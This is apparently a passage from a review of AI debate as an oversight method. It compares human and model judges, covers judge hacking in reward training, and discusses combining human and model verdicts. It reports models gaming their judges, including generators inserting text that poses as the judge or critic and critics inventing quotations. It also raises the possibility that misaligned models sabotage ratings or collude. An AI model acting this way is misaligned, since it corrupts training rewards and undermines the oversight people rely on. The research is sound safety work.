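| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
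|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's fall was not (p = .068). Three small open models also got worse, and Gemma-3-4B fell the most, from 72.3% to 47.5% (p < .01). Much of this fall came from Gemma's tendency to choose whichever argument came first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when the true side came second.

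### Gain and final accuracy

People gained about three times as many points from debate as GPT-5.2 but still finished 33 points behind it. The model is the better choice of judge for these particular questions because its final accuracy is higher. But the models had probably seen the facts in training, as Carro and colleagues point out, so they didn't need a debate to establish, for example, that Concorde had flown. For questions the judge cannot already answer, the gain from debate is more informative than final accuracy, because it leaves out what the judge knew beforehand.

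Gain in percentage points has a weakness too, since a judge who starts at 93% can gain at most seven points. The share of wrong answers that a judge corrects is a fairer measure in this respect. People corrected 35% of theirs, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each corrected 43%. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 63% but abandoned about as many right answers. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected only 18% and abandoned far more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. The contrast in the paper's title therefore fits Claude Sonnet 4 and the small open models, but not GPT-5.2. These shares are rough because the counts are small, most questions appear twice in the models' figures, and a person who was only guessing has less reason to stick to an answer.

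The human gain may also be smaller than 16 points. Two more groups, of 127 and 105 people, read debates in the same way before discussing them. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, a gain of about ten points. The 92 people in the main group had started unusually low, below chance.

### Juries

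Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges by sorting 216 of the people who had read debates into 72 groups of three after the fact and counting their votes. Majority verdicts were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more confident people more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3% (p = .028 for both improvements). Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy further, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

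Panels of models did not gain significantly from debate, and seven judges did no better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, as members in the minority gave way whether or not they were right. Panels of seven drawn from different models did improve with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006). Those panels also had varied personas, so the mixture of models may not explain the improvement. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and voting cannot remove a mistake that most of them share.

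### Whether models can stand in for people

A model that stands in for people in research has to match their mistakes as well as their accuracy. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, plain GPT-4o and the human judges were each right about 70% of the time in debates, but they agreed on only 67.9% of claims. Two judges of that accuracy whose mistakes were unrelated would agree on about 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and some of the extra agreement must come from claims that are hard for everyone. Giving GPT-4o a participant's persona made it more accurate in debates but no more like the participant, since agreement fell to 66.1%.

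The result also depends heavily on which model is the judge. On the questions from Carro and colleagues, an experimenter using only GPT-5.2 would have concluded that debate helps, and one using only Gemma-3-4B would have concluded that it does serious harm. Neither could have known in advance from the models themselves which one was closer to human judges.

Carro and colleagues tried to remove the models' initial advantage by instructing them to hold a true or a false general belief, for instance that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This lowered average accuracy to about 50%, but the models then behaved unlike people who really held such beliefs. The 45 people in the main debate group who began with a false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when instructed to hold one, although without such instructions it had corrected 13 of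 its 30 errors. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that keeps the false belief may just be playing its assigned role.

The gap in ability between judge and debaters is another difficulty. Several of Carro and colleagues' judge models were not far behind Claude Opus 4.5, so they had little to learn from it. The researchers suggest that debate may work best at a moderate gap, with Claude Sonnet 4 too close to the debaters and the small open models too weak to evaluate them. But they presume that the gap was widest for people, who did benefit, so a single scale of ability doesn't explain the pattern well. The conditions that Elasky and colleagues found fit the pattern somewhat better. People who know nothing about exascale computing can learn a lot from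 a debater who does, if they can tell which claims are sound. Gemma also had something to learn, but it seems to have based its judgments on the order of the arguments.

Model judges have resembled human judges most closely when the judges had to get their facts from the debaters. In the hidden-story experiment by Khan and colleagues, for example, the formats ranked in the same order for both. Knowledge from training helps little with the plot of an obscure story, so models lacked the main advantage they had in the later studies. Hidden-text tasks are therefore probably the safest ones for using a model in place of a human judge. However, they are a poor guide to supervising a program or a proof, where nothing is hidden from the judge.

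## Training on a model judge's verdicts, and the case for keeping people

A test on finished transcripts measures how often a judge errs on the arguments debaters produced, but training changes the arguments they produce. Suppose a judge rejects 99 out of 100 wrong answers and accepts the other one because it ends with a confident phrase. That is an excellent score, but training rewards the phrase whenever it works, and eventually most answers will contain it. This is judge hacking, the kind of reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors.

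Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured judge hacking in a simple case without debate. Two small language models practised school maths problems, and their only reward was the score a fixed model judge gave their solutions. With one judge of 3 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), acceptance of the smaller model's solutions rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a judge of 1 billion parameters, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

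Before training began, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. Judges with a higher AUC were generally hacked less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and the depth of hacking, over 12 pairings of model and judge). But AUC was only a rough guide. Two judges with an AUC of 0.84 each accepted a little over a quarter of the smaller model's wrong solutions at the start, and later in training one accepted 76% of them and the other 86%. Even the best judge, about fifteen times the size of the model it was judging, went from accepting 16% of wrong solutions to accepting 47%, so using a much larger judge is not enough by itself to prevent hacking.

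Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found an early sign that an opponent helps. They trained a small model to win debates about science fiction stories hidden from the judge. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, but training a consultant, which argues without an opponent, brought no such gain. The debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story after training, while the consultants seem to have learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they were trained with. A second, untrained judge ranked the debaters at different stages of training almost exactly as the first did (correlation 0.98), but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51).

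Rebuttal contributed little to the judge's accuracy, which was 77% in debates and 75% when the judge read arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's. Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers in advance, so training could improve the arguments but not the answers.

### Adding a critic to training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test in which the answers could improve. The Google DeepMind team included several of the researchers behind the 2024 experiments with weak judges. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved a competition maths problem as the generator, then read the solution and argued against it as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the generator's final answer was correct. The judge stayed fixed throughout and never saw the true answers, which the researchers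 used only for measurement.

The judge voted eight times on each exchange. The generator's reward was the share of votes it received, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six votes out of eight for the generator gave them 0.75 and 0.25. The baseline had no critic, and the judge voted on the solution alone. A third version replaced the judge with an automatic check against the true answers, which gave a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

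Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepted, TN the number of wrong ones it rejected, FP the number of wrong ones it accepted, and FN the number of correct ones it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Like macro-F1, MCC is low for a judge that looks accurate only because it approves nearly everything.

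Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. The generator learned to insert comments posing as the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy remained near its peak.

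On problems held out from training, peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore gained 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

This is the basis for the team's headline figure, that debate recovers 45% of the performance gap. The upper limit comes from a single training run, so the percentage is less certain than the ranking. The team also needed the true answers to find each peak. A developer without those answers would not know when to stop training, so Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point higher peak less important than the fact that accuracy held up as training continued.

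Slower training could explain part of the delay in hacking under debate. To keep debate stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's and used only half of each batch to train the generator, so at any given step the generator had been trained less to please the judge. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how a baseline trained as slowly would have done.

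### Weaker judges and dishonest critics

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The generator hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator answer the critic helped more, bringing accuracy close to what the ordinary judge had achieved with a critique alone. The ordinary judge gained nothing from a rebuttal. It makes sense that a judge that cannot solve the problem needs more from the debaters, but these debaters did not argue carefully. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the generator answered with accusations in capital letters.

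The critic also learned to hack the ordinary judge. In most runs its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on getting them rejected, and late in training it rarely conceded. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge favoured, and soon won almost every debate. The researchers restored the balance by penalising critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, but these limits may also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

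The judge was part of the problem. In a separate experiment, the researchers used true answers to train the critic alone. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdicts too rarely.

Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Kenton and colleagues report that the generator's accuracy rose there too, but that the critic misled the judge with spurious objections and hacking got worse. They suspect that the other team restricted its model's reasoning to leave room for improvement, because the model could already solve most of the problems. Whatever the cause, the two results show that a generator's answers can improve while the judge's verdicts become less reliable.

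Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same question without training anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers imitated training by selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest, and they could also select the critiques that hurt a solution most. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect, and selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference.

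This fits poorly with a preliminary finding by Kenton and colleagues that a critic that does not learn alongside the generator is no better than having no critic. One possible reason is that selection works on each question separately, while training can find a trick that works on all of them. Kenton and colleagues found that skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at maths, and they suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems. Arcadia Alignment's main tests also used only 28 questions, too few to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

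### The case for model judges

The DeepMind team's reasons for using model judges are largely practical. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that most tasks have some part that no program can check. Tests can show that code runs, for example, but not that other programmers can maintain it. Training also requires a great many attempts, and a single attempt at a long task can produce a transcript of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

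Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore expect each generation of models to provide the reward for training the next, while people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. In 2024 the team was training its model judges to be better proxies for human ones, mainly to speed up research, and still expected people to judge when the time came to align a real model. It did not rule out model judges for that purpose, but wanted much more validation first. The 2026 experiments do not provide that validation, because they compare the judge's verdicts with true answers in maths and not with what people would have decided.

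One argument for keeping human judges is that debate is meant to narrow a dispute to one small claim, so the judge doesn't have to read millions of tokens. But the exchanges in these experiments were too short to narrow the dispute very far, and nobody has yet trained a model on debates that do. Even if a person needed only a minute per verdict, a hundred thousand verdicts would take about 1,700 hours. The original proposal addressed this by training a model to predict people's verdicts, which saves time but also gives the debaters a fixed model to exploit.

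The team's best reply is that replacing the model judge with a person would not remove the problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong training against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent the source. Liu and colleagues' experiment with rhetorical techniques suggests that people have such flaws too. On this view, the opposing debater has to provide the protection, and the judge only has to be good enough for the debate to work.

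### What people might add

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), another Google DeepMind project, gives several reasons for keeping people involved. It shares three authors with the debate training paper, so this is more a difference over where human effort is worth most than a dispute between rival groups.

The first reason for keeping human judges is that people and models make different mistakes. A debater that has learned to fool a model judge may not fool a person, and a person and a model judging together should be harder to fool than either alone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, which makes shared blind spots likely.

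Trust is another reason to keep human judges. A capable model might sabotage its ratings on purpose, and institutions have far more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest models. Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede part of this. They acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win, and that misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude and to train them in a way that discourages it. In one mild test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the generator to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. They did not test a model that had learned to deceive.

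Questions of value differ from maths problems, where a person and a model can both be wrong. Jain and colleagues argue that human preferences are themselves the standard for what people want, so a model's verdict can only be a prediction of them. They accept that models may become very good at such predictions, but doubt that models can work out what people want in completely new situations without asking. Human values also change, so a predictor would need fresh human verdicts to stay accurate.

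This argument does not require a person to judge every debate. Jain and colleagues allow that models might do all the rating in training while people write the rules, supply data for training the raters and check the raters' work. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a similar role for people. Researchers still disagree about how much human judgement the process needs, and whether people can still contribute anything once the models are more accurate.

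### Combining human and model verdicts

Jain and colleagues compared how well a model and people could judge the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The model, which could search the web, was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes among them were right 80.6% of the time.

But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, its accuracy dropped to 60.5%, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the model's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3% (p = .012). When people also saw the search results and quotations the model had found, combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

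Showing people more of the model's work did not help. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unaided raters on sentences the model had got right but worse on those it had got wrong, an effect Jain and colleagues call over-reliance. When raters saw only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right and did not fall where it was wrong. In a simple form of debate, raters saw one case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". They did not over-rely on the model, but their accuracy did not improve either. The model had not been trained to argue both sides, and the raters had twice as much text to read as in any other condition.

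These gains may be fragile. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, and some of the people who saw the evidence had practised in earlier rounds. In a later round, individual raters had improved to 82.7% without help, and the evidence no longer made a difference. Seeing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them worse.

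The method also misses many of the model's errors, which matters for training. The model made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people. It made the rest, more than half, confidently, and no person saw them. A model trained against this combined judge would be rewarded for causing more errors of that kind.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 3,957 questions, including whether a model was lying and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of them, and groups of three people on 62.5%. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 78.0%.

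That figure is a generous upper limit, because it counts lucky guesses as useful knowledge and the researchers chose tasks that were hard for models. But the comparison with a second model supports the claim that people and models make different mistakes. The errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for those of people and a model. Adding people to a model also gave a higher upper limit than adding the other model.

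It was difficult to turn that potential into better verdicts. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for deciding when to believe the people. Even when they chose the best rule for each after seeing the results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of whichever source was better alone. People did worse with two kinds of AI assistance where human help was most needed. Unaided people were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but only 20.6% when Sonnet offered them three possible answers with reasons. Accuracy at recognising detailed plans that were unsafe also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2%. The researchers did not randomly assign people to these conditions, so differences between the groups may account for some of the decline.

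Rishub Jain, a lead author of both studies, has since left Google DeepMind to start Sampura Research, a nonprofit that aims first to build better judges by combining people and models. Its founders also expect people's role to shrink as models improve, but think human strengths will remain useful for many years.

The results so far offer some support to both sides. Those who favour model judges can say that people added at most a few points, that the gain depended on careful design, and that assistance tends to make human raters judge as the model does. A developer worried about shared mistakes could also mix model judges from different companies, although Sonnet and Gemini still shared more errors with each other than with people.

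The best argument for keeping people concerns the audits that the DeepMind team itself wants. Kenton and colleagues had the answers to the maths problems, so they could see the judge failing. For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest checking against a stronger model that is kept out of training. That would catch only the errors that the stronger model does not share. Shi and colleagues, citing Voudouris and colleagues' *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), observe that oversight today ultimately rests on human judgement. A human audit would add to the models' verdicts only if the auditors reached at least some of their conclusions before seeing those verdicts.
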